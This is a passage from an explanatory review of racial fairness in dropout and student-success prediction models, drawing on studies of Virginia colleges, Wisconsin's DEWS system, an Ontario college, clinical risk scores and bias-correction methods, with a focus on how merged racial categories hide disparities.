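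The clean results for the smallest groups are less informative. The test set included only 36 Asian students. About 17% of all students in the test set fell short of a C average, and if Asian students did so at the same rate, their false positive rate would depend on about six people. Sanchez also merged Native American, Native Hawaiian and multiracial students because there were so few of them. More than 90% of the merged group was multiracial, so its results provide almost no information about Native American students.

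In *Examining the Algorithmic Fairness in Predicting High School Dropouts*, Pan and Zhang used the same national high-school survey as Jeong and colleagues but kept Black, Asian and White pupils in separate groups. They tested whether the model still treated the groups differently when pupils had similar family circumstances, earlier maths results and engagement with school. The result depended on the threshold, the predicted chance of dropping out above which the model flags a pupil.

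For a neural network given each pupil's race and gender, they found statistically significant differences between Black and White pupils at thresholds below about 0.51, and between Asian and White pupils at thresholds from 0.35 to 0.80. At a threshold of 0.6, then, the only difference they found was between Asian and White pupils, whom other researchers combine into one comparison group. They don't report how large the differences were, and they made no comparison for Hispanic pupils.

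### Black and White students at Virginia's community colleges

Bird, Castleman and Song (2023), in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, compared only Black and White students but had enough data to examine how the disparity changes with a student's level of risk. They built two logistic regression models for Virginia's community colleges. One, tested on about 754,000 course enrolments, predicted whether a student would pass a course with at least a C. The other predicted whether a student would complete a degree or certificate within six years.

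Both models overestimated the chances of success for Black students with low predictions. In the bottom 30% of the course model's predictions, 53.8% of White students passed, compared with 47.2% of Black students. A college that offered help to the bottom tenth would miss some Black students who were at greater risk than the White students it contacted. Bird and colleagues estimate that correcting this would increase the number of Black students offered help by 23%.

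The usual error rates suggest the opposite. Among students who did not pass, the model wrongly predicted success for 47.6% of White students and a smaller share of Black students. By that measure, the model was harsher on Black students and would direct more help towards them. Both findings are correct. The model flagged a larger share of the Black students who failed because Black students had a lower pass rate and more of them received low predictions. But at the same low prediction, a Black student was still more likely to fail than a White student.

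The same reversal appears in Gándara and colleagues' random forest. The model had predicted failure for 19% of Black graduates, compared with 12% of White graduates. Yet among the students it predicted would fail, 26% of Black students graduated, compared with 47% of White students. Hispanic students were in between, at 34%. Bird and colleagues' comparison can't show whether this is also true of Hispanic students in Virginia.

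Bird and colleagues found that the problem was more than twice as severe for new students as for returning ones. Colleges know little about students in their first term, and Black students were more likely to be in their first term because fewer of them stayed enrolled. Training the models on equal numbers of Black and other students did not solve the problem.

Their study also helps to show how finer racial labels affect accuracy and fairness, which Yu and colleagues' coarse label left open. Adding each student's race to the course model made its predictions fairer by their measure, but adding it to the degree model made predictions slightly less fair. The AUC hardly changed in either case. Sanchez, who used separate racial labels, likewise found almost the same accuracy with race (82.9%) and without it (83.2%). But when Pan and Zhang removed race and gender together, nearly all the racial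 differences they had detected disappeared, while a gender difference appeared in the neural network. Finer labels thus seem to do little for overall accuracy, as Yu and colleagues found with their single label. They can still change which students the errors affect, and whether predictions become fairer varies from model to model.

### What each comparison can reveal

| Study | Groups compared | What the comparison can reveal |
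|---|---|---|
| Gándara and colleagues | Black, Hispanic, White, multiracial, and Asian with Pacific Islander; also two merged categories | Differences among the larger groups, and how much merging hides |
| Yu and colleagues | Underrepresented students and all others | An average gap, but not which groups it affects |
| Jeong and colleagues | Black, Hispanic and Native American together; White and Asian together | An average gap, but not which groups it affects |
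| Anderson and colleagues | Eight groups, each against everyone else | Differences for the four largest groups; too few Native American and Pacific Islander students to judge |
| Sanchez | Black, Hispanic, Asian, and a merged group of the smallest, each against White | Opposite patterns for Black and Hispanic students; almost nothing about Native American students |
| Pan and Zhang | Black against White; Asian against White | Differences inside the usual comparison category; nothing about Hispanic pupils |
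| Bird and colleagues | Black against White | How the disparity varies with risk; nothing about other groups |

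## What do audits of early-warning systems in use reveal about separate groups?

Researchers usually audit models they built themselves, whose predictions no school acts on. Error rates by race have been published for very few of the systems that schools and colleges use. Yet such systems are common. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) cites a federal survey in which 52% of respondents had some kind of early-warning system by the 2014–15 school year. The best-documented system is Wisconsin's, and its racial gaps became public after a journalist obtained unpublished research from the state.

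### How Wisconsin scored its pupils

Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction began using the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012. The department had first asked for $20 million to send directly to struggling districts, but the governor cut that money from the budget, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023).

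DEWS estimated the chance that each pupil in grades six to nine would finish high school within four years. It used more than 40 features, including attendance, suspensions, test scores, race, gender and family income. The department's guide for schools didn't mention that race was one of them.

Each pupil received a score from 0 to 100 with a margin of error, usually about 3 points. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a pupil was "high risk" if the whole range within that margin was below 78.5, and "moderate risk" if the range included 78.5. A pupil with a score of 74 would therefore usually be high risk, and one with a score of 80 moderate risk. Each year about 11% of pupils were high risk and 6% were moderate risk.

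Twice a year, schools received a list of their pupils with a red, yellow or green label beside each name. Counsellors mainly used it to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department recommended starting with the high-risk pupils but left schools to decide how to help them, and nobody systematically recorded what help followed. In Racine, middle schools once used the labels to choose pupils for a programme that included sending disruptive pupils to a separate classroom. A false alarm there could have worse consequences for a pupil than an unnecessary talk with a counsellor.

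### Who received the false alarms?

In PBS Wisconsin's *Todd Feathers on the Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System*, Feathers, who reported The Markup's investigation, said that 97% of DEWS's predictions of graduation were correct. That figure is less impressive in a state where about 90% of pupils graduate on time. The system's predictions of failure were wrong nearly three-quarters of the time, partly because the department had chosen to accept more false alarms.

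Wisconsin had known since 2021 that its early-warning system's predictions were unfair, according to The Markup. Privacy International's *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts* summarizes the investigation and reports that the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils than for White pupils, and 18 points higher for Hispanic pupils.

"False alarm rate" can mean the share of flagged pupils who go on to graduate, or the share of graduates whom the system had flagged, which is the false negative rate. The first meaning doesn't fit the other evidence. Under that meaning, flagged Black pupils would have graduated 42 percentage points more often than flagged White pupils, so at most 58% of flagged White pupils could have graduated. But Perdomo and colleagues found that White pupils graduated more often than non-White pupils with the same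 score. The published gaps are therefore probably in the false negative rate.

The gaps are large enough that a combined figure would still have revealed a problem, but it would have understated the problem for Black pupils. The size of the combined gap depends on how many graduates each group contributes. Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Data Elements and Equity 2023* (2023) puts Hispanic pupils at 13% of enrolment and Black pupils at 9%, and The Markup gives their on-time graduation rates as 82% and 71%. If the pupils whom DEWS scored had the same mix, the results would be:

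| | Gap to White pupils in false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Black | 42 points |
| Hispanic | 18 points |
| Black and Hispanic combined | About 27 points |
| All "students of color" combined | About 18 points |

(The last row also includes multiracial, Asian and Native American pupils, who make up 10% of enrolment. It assumes that 90% of them graduate and that their false alarm rate equals the White rate, because the published gaps don't cover them.)

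Under those assumptions, a single figure for students of color would match the Hispanic gap and be less than half the Black gap. A district with mostly Black students that relied on that figure would greatly underestimate how many of its future graduates the system had flagged.

Abigail Swetz, a spokesperson for the department, denied that the analysis was racist and told The Markup, "It's math that reflects our systems." This is partly right. In Wisconsin, 94% of White pupils and 71% of Black pupils graduated on time, so even a perfectly calibrated model would probably flag a larger share of Black graduates than of White graduates. But DEWS was not well calibrated, and its errors were larger for some groups than for others.

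Perdomo and colleagues compared the scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders with whether they later graduated on time. The department had said a score of 60 meant that 60% of similar pupils in earlier years had graduated on time. The scores were too low for everyone, especially White pupils. White pupils with scores of around 35 graduated at a rate of 80%, the same rate as non-White pupils with scores of around 60. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would reach these White pupils first, although both groups were equally likely to graduate.

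DEWS flagged too many Black pupils who would graduate, yet it could also place non-White pupils too low on the list for help. Bird and colleagues found both problems in Virginia's community colleges. The Wisconsin ranking result, though, comes from a merged category. Perdomo and colleagues compared White pupils with all other pupils, a group that included Black, Hispanic, Asian, Pacific Islander, Native American and multiracial pupils. If the scores for Asian pupils were off by as much as those for White pupils, for example, the combined result would understate how far down the list Black pupils fell.

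The state could have separated even the smaller groups. Native American pupils are about 1% of enrolment, which would be roughly 2,000 of the 215,000 pupils. When Feathers requested the system's records for *Agency predictive model documentation (Department of Public Instruction)* (2021), however, the department withheld values for any group of fewer than 20 pupils. This protected pupils' privacy but prevented him from checking the errors for small groups in individual districts.

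### Did the labels help anyone graduate?

Perdomo and colleagues measured the effect of a label by comparing pupils just above and just below the cut-off between moderate and high risk. These pupils had almost identical scores, so a difference in their graduation rates would probably be due to the label and whatever help came with it. The high-risk label raised the on-time graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6, so the label may have helped or done nothing. The Markup had reported, from a pre-publication version of the study, that DEWS had no effect, which is a stronger claim than the revised paper supports.

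They reached the same conclusion when they looked only at non-White pupils. A separate estimate for Black pupils would be even less certain, because the main comparison had only 1,888 pupils.

The estimated effect of about 5 points is also much too small to explain the 42-point gap in false alarms. A flagged pupil who graduates because a counsellor stepped in counts as an error, so successful help makes a warning system look less accurate.

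The use of race became harder to defend without a clear benefit. In *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* (García Mathewson, 2023), Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, said the state might be violating civil rights if the labels stigmatised pupils and didn't raise graduation rates. Christopher Lyons, a Black graduate of a school in Kenosha, said the labels made students of colour feel "like they automatically have less".

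Perdomo and colleagues proposed predicting dropout from features of schools and districts alone. Wisconsin's schools are so segregated that this works almost as well as using individual features too. Among the 11% of pupils rated least likely to graduate on time, 68% did so, compared with 61% when the model also used individual features. Five high schools, where over two-thirds of pupils are Black or Hispanic, account for 10% of the state's dropouts. Extra money for those schools would reach many of the pupils at risk without labelling any of them. However, struggling pupils in successful districts would lose priority. Kennise Perry, for example, moved from Milwaukee, where 49% of pupils are Black, to suburban Waukesha, where 6% are, and thought her schools had probably considered her high risk. Under the proposal, a pupil like her could lose priority by moving.

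A state that stops using race to make predictions still needs to record it, because otherwise nobody can compare the errors for Black and Hispanic pupils.

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction has since paused DEWS, along with a similar system for college and career readiness, from 12 October 2023. In a letter to districts, the department said it was pausing them to explore tools that would meet schools' current needs, and didn't mention race or errors. In August 2026, its website still said that the data were unavailable and that the future of both systems was under evaluation.

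### Correcting predictions from outside the model

Wisconsin's department controlled its own model, but a college that buys a system usually can't change the model. It can adjust the predictions afterwards, and McConvey and colleagues tested six ways to do this for the public college in Ontario. They couldn't experiment on the live system, so they used their replica and acted as if they had no access to its inner workings. The replica's exact error rates may differ from those of the model the college uses.

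The researchers tested the corrections on 42,138 student records not used to train the model, 24,400 from domestic students and 17,738 from international students. Without correction, the model predicted success for 76% of domestic students and 92% of international students. Judging by the figures, about 66% and 84% completed their programmes, so the model overpredicted success for both groups.

| Correction | Domestic false negative rate | Domestic false positive rate | International false negative rate | International false positive rate | Predictions changed |
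|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 43.8% | 1.9% | 56.3% | – |
| One new threshold for everyone | 5.2% | 49.9% | 1.9% | 56.4% | 942 |
| A separate adjustment for each group | 7.9% | 43.8% | 1.9% | 56.3% | 0 |
| Changing borderline predictions by group | 11.7% | 38.4% | 1.7% | 58.2% | 1,141 |
| Reversing predictions with high "bias scores" | 7.9% | 43.8% | 2.2% | 55.1% | 76 |
| Correcting predictions for the "unprivileged" group | 7.9% | 43.8% | 1.0% | 77.3% | 706 |
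| Forcing equal rates of predicted success | 37.1% | 16.4% | 50.0% | 8.7% | 15,485 |

The "unprivileged" correction made matters much worse for struggling international students. As McConvey and colleagues implemented it, the method treats the smallest group as disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group, so it changed 706 of their predictions to success, although the model already predicted success for them more often than for domestic students. Judging by the error rates, about 580 of the 706 were students who didn't complete their programmes, and advisers would no longer have had a reason to contact them.

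The borderline method relied on the same assumption. When McConvey and colleagues set it to favour the group with the lower rate of predicted success instead, the gap in predicted success fell from 16.1 points to 8.6. But the false positive rate for domestic students rose to 49.9%, so advisers would have missed more of those who did not succeed. The "unprivileged" method changed nothing with the same setting.

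Forcing equal rates nearly achieved statistical parity, but the college would have had to contact about half of all students. With 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have had to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term.

McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for corrections that improve the figures on a dashboard without reducing the harm to students. In their clearest example, the bias-score method almost closed a 3.5-point gap between men and women in false negative rates, but it raised the false positive rate from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men. A college that reported only the equal opportunity measure would have announced a success while overlooking many more struggling students of both sexes.

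### What does "international" combine?

"International" is also an aggregate category, combining students from every country, whether or not they grew up speaking English. Like the college, the replica uses separate models for domestic and international students. The 56.3% false positive rate is an average over all international students.

The data could probably have supported a finer audit, since they included citizenship, permanent country of residence and first language. A country that supplied 5% of the international students would have had nearly 900 in the test set. If those students completed their programmes at the average rate for international students, about 140 would not have finished, which is enough for a rough false positive rate. The mix of countries may also have changed over the 15 years of records, since international enrolment at Ontario's colleges grew sixfold between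 2009 and 2019.

The "domestic" category is just as broad. The features McConvey and colleagues list don't include race, so the audit can't show how the model treats Black or Indigenous students in Canada. First language and date of immigration could at least have separated some recent immigrants from other domestic students.

Some of the corrections, however, would have worked poorly with finer groups. The method that adjusts each group separately predicts failure for everyone in a group with fewer than 20 students in the training data. McConvey and colleagues also abandoned a seventh method because it accepts only two groups and would have taken months to run even on those. A college that can count errors for 30 nationalities may therefore have no ready-made way to correct them.

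The smallest category in the study, "unknown gender", combined non-binary students, those who declined to answer and those with missing data. It had 42 students in the test set. The model wrongly predicted failure for a third of those who succeeded, apparently six out of 18, but because the category combines these groups, it is impossible to tell how many of the six were non-binary.

### What can a customer check?

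Some colleges buy a finished product, such as EAB's Navigate360. Others buy a platform that chooses and trains a model automatically. The Ontario college has such a platform, and even its data scientists could see little of the automated process. They could add features but couldn't alter the algorithm.

A college in this position can still run a basic audit if it has each student's prediction, the eventual result and its own demographic records. It can then count the errors for Black, Hispanic and Native American students separately, even if the vendor puts them in one category. To test calibration, it also needs the predicted probabilities.

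The college should save the predictions its advisers used. In Wisconsin, schools received preliminary scores at the start of the year, but the department later replaced them and kept only the final scores. The labels changed for very few pupils, but in a small group a few changes could matter. The college should also record which students received help, since otherwise it can't tell a false alarm from a successful intervention. McConvey and colleagues had no such records for Ontario.

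The college needs the vendor's cooperation to answer other questions. Without it, the college can't see whether the model uses race, or whether it receives separate labels for Black and Hispanic students or a single one for both. It can't find out how many Native American students were in the training data. It also can't change one student's race and rerun the model to see whether the prediction changes. McConvey and colleagues had to build substitute models to run that test, and a substitute may not respond as the original would.

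Gándara and Anahideh (2025), in *Using AI to predict student success in higher education*, recommend full access to the model where possible, and otherwise regular performance reports from the vendor. A single error rate for all underrepresented students would be of little use here, so the contract should name the groups the vendor must report on and require the number of students and errors in each.

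McConvey and colleagues want contracts to go further and require regular audits, details of the training data and remedies when disparities exceed an agreed limit. Colleges may struggle to get these terms, they explain, because a few large companies dominate the market and many colleges lack the staff to judge a vendor's claims. Even a contractual right to audit can be useless if the vendor doesn't cooperate. A college with little bargaining power might do best to insist on receiving every student's predicted probability, so that it can count the errors for each group itself.

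## Do the standard racial categories hide differences too?

A college that counts a model's errors separately for Black, Hispanic and Native American students still has only an average for each group, and a group may include students of many national origins. The best evidence on whether these averages hide differences comes from medicine, where some hospitals record patients' origins in detail and see enough patients to compare the groups.

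### Twenty-six groups at one hospital

Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, used records of about 418,000 visits to the emergency department of a Boston hospital. Patients could describe themselves with a broad label such as "Asian" or a more specific one such as "Asian – Chinese". This gave 26 detailed groups within four broad categories:

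| Broad category | Detailed groups | Smallest group | Visits by patients who gave only the broad label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 5 | Korean (774 visits) | 39% |
| Black | 4 | Caribbean (3,625 visits) | 83% |
| Hispanic | 11 | Cuban (779 visits) | 9% |
| White | 6 | Eastern European (1,297 visits) | 92% |

(Patients who gave only the broad label count as a detailed group of their own.)

Movva and colleagues tested five risk scores, none of which used race, on three outcomes: admission to hospital, death or transfer to intensive care, and a return visit within 72 hours. Two of the scores were standard formulas based on age and vital signs. The other three were logistic regressions that they trained, one for each outcome.

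They measured performance in four ways. Two were error rates, the share of patients with the outcome whom the score missed and the share of patients without it whom the score wrongly flagged. The third was the AUC. The fourth was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of flagged patients have the outcome as staff lower the threshold to catch more of the patients who have it.

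For the three trained models, at least one detailed group differed significantly from its broad category in 34 of the 48 combinations of outcome, measure and category. False alarm rates differed in all 12 combinations of outcome and category, and the AUC differed in six. On the precision-recall measure, the admission model did worse for Colombian, Mexican and South American patients than for Hispanic patients as a whole, and better for Salvadoran patients. For all three outcomes, the models did worse for Brazilian patients, whom the study counted as White, than for White patients as a whole. But this measure tends to be lower in groups where the outcome is rarer, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean the model ranks those patients badly.

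For each outcome and measure, Movva and colleagues then compared the standard deviation across the four broad categories (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian) with the average standard deviation across the detailed groups inside each category. The variation inside the categories was larger in 9 of 12 cases, and in some it was more than twice as large. In most cases, an auditor who compared patients only by broad category would therefore have missed more variation than they found.

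Chance could produce the same pattern, because rates for small groups vary more. To guard against this, the researchers trained and tested each model on 1,000 random splits of the data, with 70% of patients in the test set to give small groups as many test cases as possible. They multiplied each p-value by 312, the number of comparisons. They also shrank the broad categories to about 15% of their size, making them no larger on average than the detailed groups. The variation inside the categories was still larger in the same nine cases.

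All 1,000 splits reuse the same patients, which remains a weakness. But for the two standard formulas, Movva and colleagues used bootstrapping, which resamples the records with replacement and largely avoids this problem, and they found many of the same differences.

### Why the scores worked differently

The results only partly support the explanation that a model learns little about groups with few records. Group size was related to two of the four measures for return visits, but it had no significant relationship with any of the four for hospital admission or for death and intensive care.

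Differences in how often each outcome occurred explained more, since the groups with unusual error rates often had unusual outcome rates too. For example, the hospital admitted Brazilian patients less often than White patients as a whole, and the model missed more of the Brazilian patients who needed admission but gave fewer false alarms for them. Outcome rates can't be the whole explanation, though, because the AUC also varied between groups and didn't correlate with outcome rates.

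The groups also had different health problems. Hypothyroidism, for example, was almost three times as common among Indian patients as among other Asian patients. The same information could also predict outcomes differently in different groups. To test this, Movva and colleagues fitted two regressions within each broad category. The first gave each detailed group its own baseline risk but used the same weights for everyone, while the second let the weights differ between groups. The second fitted significantly better in all four categories, both for admission and for death or intensive care. Even the weight on the urgency score that nurses assign on arrival differed between groups in three of the four categories.

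This is aggregation bias inside the standard categories, so raising or lowering every score in a category by the same amount would not remove it.

### Some categories hide more than others

Two studies of PREVENT, a set of equations for predicting heart disease and stroke, suggest that the amount hidden varies from category to category. Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander*, followed 542,848 adults in Southern California for up to ten years. They divided the average predicted risk by the observed rate, so a figure above 1 means that the equation overestimated risk:

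| | Basic equation | With extra measurements |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Pacific Islander | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Asian | 1.18 | 0.96 |
| – Korean | 1.39 | 1.07 |
| – Chinese | 1.29 | 0.99 |
| – Filipino | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| – Southeast Asian, except Vietnamese and Filipino | 1.04 | 0.83 |

The basic equation overestimated risk for Asian adults and underestimated it for Pacific Islanders, whom many datasets put in the same category. The combined figure, weighted by the number of heart attacks, strokes and other events in each group, would be about 1.15. Adding the extra measurements, such as blood sugar and neighbourhood deprivation, would change it to about 0.94. The equation would then seem more accurate for the whole category, although it had become less accurate for Pacific Islanders.

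Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association’s PREVENT Equations*, found much less variation among Hispanic patients in Northern California. The equation ranked patients by risk about equally well in each Hispanic group, and the relationship between predicted and actual risk was similar. But among Asian patients, predicted risk ranged from 1.23 times the observed rate for Japanese patients to 1.54 times for Chinese patients. Yan and colleagues describe the differences within both categories as small.

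The Hispanic result is only partly reassuring, because half of the Hispanic patients were in a group called "other Hispanic" and only 44 of the Puerto Rican patients developed heart disease or had a stroke. Still, it shows that splitting a category may reveal little, at least for some models.

### Do finer labels make a fairer model?

A developer has to choose which racial labels to use in training a model, as well as in measuring its errors. In *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) compared three sets of labels using 2018 census survey data from California. They trained an ordinary neural network and five fairness algorithms on the same records and changed only the racial labels. The first set put Asian and Pacific Islander people in one group, the second split them into two, and the third split them into more than ten, including Hmong, Cambodian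 and Indian. The experiment included only detailed groups with at least 300 people, of whom at least 30 had each outcome.

Wang and colleagues checked every model on the detailed groups, regardless of which labels it had received. They measured the largest gap in false negative rates between any two of these groups, using average predicted probabilities rather than yes-or-no predictions. If finer labels always helped, the third version would have had the smallest gap every time.

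In two datasets, one on income and the other on whether people took more than 20 minutes to get to work, the most detailed labels gave the smallest gap for some algorithms but not for others. On the travel data, the smallest gap was 3 percentage points, from an algorithm that received only two labels, "Asian" and "Pacific Islander". Wang and colleagues suggest that models may overfit small groups, learning chance patterns in the data instead of real ones, and that some groups are similar enough to share a label.

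The test sets contained 30% of the records, so the result for the smallest groups could depend on about nine people with the positive outcome. With more than ten groups, the largest gap is also likely to involve one of these unreliable figures. The experiment therefore gives good reason to try several sets of labels, but it can't show which set a college should use.

Another of their experiments suggests a way to test whether a group needs its own training data. They trained a model on one group at a time, using the same number of people each time, and tested it on Black women. For predicting income, the AUC was between 0.75 and 0.77 whichever group the model was trained on. For travel time, it was 0.67 after training on Black women and 0.59 after training on White men. A college could run the same test with Filipino and Chinese students, for example. If a model trained on Chinese students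 ranked Filipino students as well as a model trained on Filipino students did, the two groups could share a label in training.

Wang and colleagues' advice for audits is simpler: measure performance for the most detailed groups available, with error bars for the small ones.

### Who is in "two or more races" and "other"?

Some categories group students only because they don't fit anywhere else. A student who is Black and Korean and a student who is White and Native American both count as "two or more races", though they may have nothing in common that would affect a prediction. Wong-Campbell and colleagues note that this has been the usual way to count multiracial college students since 2010. The students in Anderson and colleagues' audit entered between 2006 and 2012, so the university may have classified similar students differently in different years.

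Federal reports count students who select Hispanic ethnicity only as Hispanic, and count other students who select more than one race as "two or more races". These rules shrink the smallest groups most. Suppose 100 students at a college select "American Indian" on their forms. Thirty of them are also Hispanic, and 45 of the others also select another race. The federal report will show 25 American Indian students. An audit that uses the reported categories will include the other 75 students' results under "Hispanic" and "two or more races". The same happens to Pacific Islander students.

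The college can avoid this if it has kept the original answers. It can report one rate for the 25 students and another for all 100. Some students will then appear in more than one row, so the rows will no longer add up to the total, but the second rate will be based on four times as many students.

The meaning of "other" varies even more from study to study. Wang and colleagues cite research on the 2000 census, in which 97% of people who chose "other" as their race also said they were Hispanic. A college would count those people as Hispanic. In Yan and colleagues' study, "other" combined Native American, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients with those who had chosen "other" themselves, so the results for that category can't be attributed to any one of these groups.

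Wang and colleagues also compared three ways of handling the "other" group in training: keeping it, moving each person in it to the racial group of the most similar person in the data, and leaving these people out. Keeping the group often worked best for predicting employment. For predicting income, no method was always best, and moving people worked better than keeping the group for two of the algorithms. When the group was left out of training, two algorithms could not make predictions for its members. Moving people automatically overrides how they describe themselves, and Wang and colleagues advise extreme caution about it.

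### Does this apply to students?

No published audit of a student-outcome model appears to report errors by detailed origin. The nearest equivalent is the study of maths software whose confusion detector worked less well for West African pupils, but that software estimated emotions rather than results. In a chapter for the OECD, Baker, Hawn and Lee report that research on algorithmic bias in education has concentrated on gender and race. Even recent work often uses only the broadest label. *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction* (2024) found that dropout was slightly easier to predict for underrepresented minorities, but did not give separate results for the groups within that category.

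The standard categories probably hide differences among students too. In Boston, error rates varied with outcome rates, and educational outcomes differ greatly by national origin, so error rates may too. The same record may also mean different things in different groups. For example, a low score on an English-language admission test may be a worse measure of ability for a student who arrived from Myanmar at 15 than for one born in California.

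The size of the differences probably won't carry over, partly because colleges select their students. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* warns that when selection has made the data unrepresentative, an audit's separate results for each group may be invalid unless the analyst makes explicit assumptions about how the selection worked. This matters most for admissions models, because a college never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have graduated there.

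A study of students would need each student's own description of their origin, the prediction that staff used, and the eventual result. To estimate a false negative rate of about 20% to within 10 points, it would need about 60 graduates from each group. If 60% of students graduate, that means 100 students per group in the test data. Few colleges enroll 100 Hmong students in one year, but a state university system could combine several years and campuses.

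The study would also have to deal with incomplete answers. In Au and colleagues' data, 24% of Asian adults gave no specific ethnicity. Asking students to write in their own answers would capture more detail but require more work. *Contesting Racial Categories* (2025) examined such answers from 24,000 students in American higher education. Some named a nationality, some a mixture of races, and some refused to be categorised. Some of these students fit none of the standard categories, and others fit more than one.

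### When to stop splitting

If "Asian" is too broad, "Southeast Asian" may be too, and so may "Vietnamese". *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (Kong, 2022) argues that defining fairness as equal rates across subgroups means either splitting groups indefinitely or choosing arbitrarily which ones to protect. *Unfairness in AI* (Blog of the APA, 2022) continues the splitting until each group contains one person. The groups become unmanageable long before that. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 groups, so a college with 5,000 students would average about five students per group.

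This is a serious objection to requiring equal rates in every possible group, but a much weaker one to making one more split, because an auditor can stop as soon as the next split would give the college no useful information. The choice of groups also doesn't have to be arbitrary. Kong also argues that categories such as race and gender matter because of the structures of oppression behind them. On that view, a history of refugee resettlement or segregated schooling is a better reason to separate two groups than the presence of a database field that distinguishes them.

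A further split is worth making if there is a reason to expect a difference, enough students to detect one, and something the college would do about it. Suppose advisers at a college suspect that its model underrates Southeast Asian students, many of whom come from refugee families. The auditor splits the Asian category and finds:

| | Graduates | False negatives | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
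| Southeast Asian | 120 | 24 | 20% |
| Other Asian | 380 | 30 | 8% |
| All Asian | 500 | 54 | 11% |

This split is worth keeping. If the model's true error rates for the two groups were equal, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 audits. The college can also act on the gap, for example by checking whether the model handles transcripts from foreign schools badly.

The auditor should then check whether something else explains the gap, such as part-time study. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes tests that can identify when harmless factors account for such variation. If part-time students of every origin have the same high error rate, the college would do better to split its students by part-time status. The Southeast Asian graduates would still have received more wrong predictions, so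 the college would need a remedy, and the explanation would help it find one.

Suppose the auditor splits the 120 Southeast Asian graduates into 60 Hmong students with 13 false negatives and 60 Vietnamese students with 11. The rates are 22% and 18%, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about two times in three, so the auditor has no good reason to report the groups separately yet. But with so few graduates, the true gap could be more than 15 points, so the college should keep recording the detailed answers and repeat the test once more students have graduated.

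## Does correcting bias for the combined category help every group inside it?

Correcting bias for the combined category does not necessarily help every group inside it. Most correction methods compare only two categories, so they can close the gap by helping one group within the combined category a great deal and another hardly at all. Gándara and colleagues tried four methods on their student data. The most effective one helped Hispanic students more than Black students, and none removed the disparities. Other methods can apply fairness constraints to many groups at once, but they offer little protection to a group with only a few dozen students.

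### Why most corrections use two groups

Fairness measures usually compare the rates of two groups, and an algorithm can reduce that one difference towards zero. With five groups there are ten pairs to compare, and reducing the difference for one pair can increase it for another.

Researchers often started with the simplest case. Kamiran and Calders, who devised a method called reweighting, deal with "only one binary sensitive attribute", according to the abstract in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. AIF360, an open-source collection of fairness tools, has the same limit. The user must name the privileged and unprivileged groups before the program can reweight the data, and can list several groups on each side, but the program treats each list as one group.

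Suppose a college's model has a false negative rate of 13% for the comparison group and 21% for the combined category, and the college requires the two rates to be equal. The following correction would meet that requirement:

| | Successful students | False negatives before | False negatives after | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 800 | 160 | 80 | 20% | 10% |
| Black | 150 | 36 | 36 | 24% | 24% |
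| Native American | 50 | 14 | 14 | 28% | 28% |
| Combined category | 1,000 | 210 | 130 | 21% | 13% |

Only Hispanic students benefit, and the gap between them and Black students grows from 4 to 14 percentage points. The college could not meet the requirement by helping only the two smaller groups, because the combined rate would still be 16% even if the model made no errors for Black and Native American graduates.

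An algorithm can produce this result simply by minimising errors. To correct a false negative, it has to predict success for some students just below the threshold, and not all of them will succeed. Suppose half of the Hispanic students in that range graduate, but only a third of the Black students do. To correct one false negative, the algorithm must then change the predictions for two Hispanic students, which adds one false positive, or for three Black students, which adds two. If features such as first language distinguish the groups, the algorithm will change the Hispanic students' predictions first.

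### How the four corrections work

Gándara and colleagues applied four bias-correction methods to their merged categories of unprivileged and privileged students. Two change the training data, and two change the training itself. They left out methods that alter finished predictions, such as those McConvey and colleagues tested in Ontario, because these often work less well and are more controversial.

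Reweighting makes some past students count more than others in training. All students with the same category and outcome get the same weight. The documentation of Holistic AI, another set of fairness tools, defines this weight as the expected share of students with that category and outcome divided by the observed share. The expected share is the share there would be if category and outcome were unrelated.

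For example, suppose that 450 of 600 privileged students and 240 of 400 unprivileged students graduated. The overall graduation rate is 69%. If both categories had that rate, unprivileged graduates would make up 27.6% of all students. They actually make up 24%, so each gets a weight of 27.6 ÷ 24 = 1.15. Unprivileged students who did not graduate get a weight of about 0.78. With these weights and the corresponding ones for privileged students, both categories have a weighted graduation rate of 69%.

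The groups inside the unprivileged category still differ, though. If half of its students are Hispanic, with a graduation rate of 65%, and half are Black, with a rate of 55%, their weighted rates are 73% and 64%. The correction moves Hispanic students above the privileged category and leaves Black students below it. If the formula were applied to each group separately, Black graduates would get a weight of 1.25 and Hispanic graduates 1.06, and every group would have a weighted rate of 69%.

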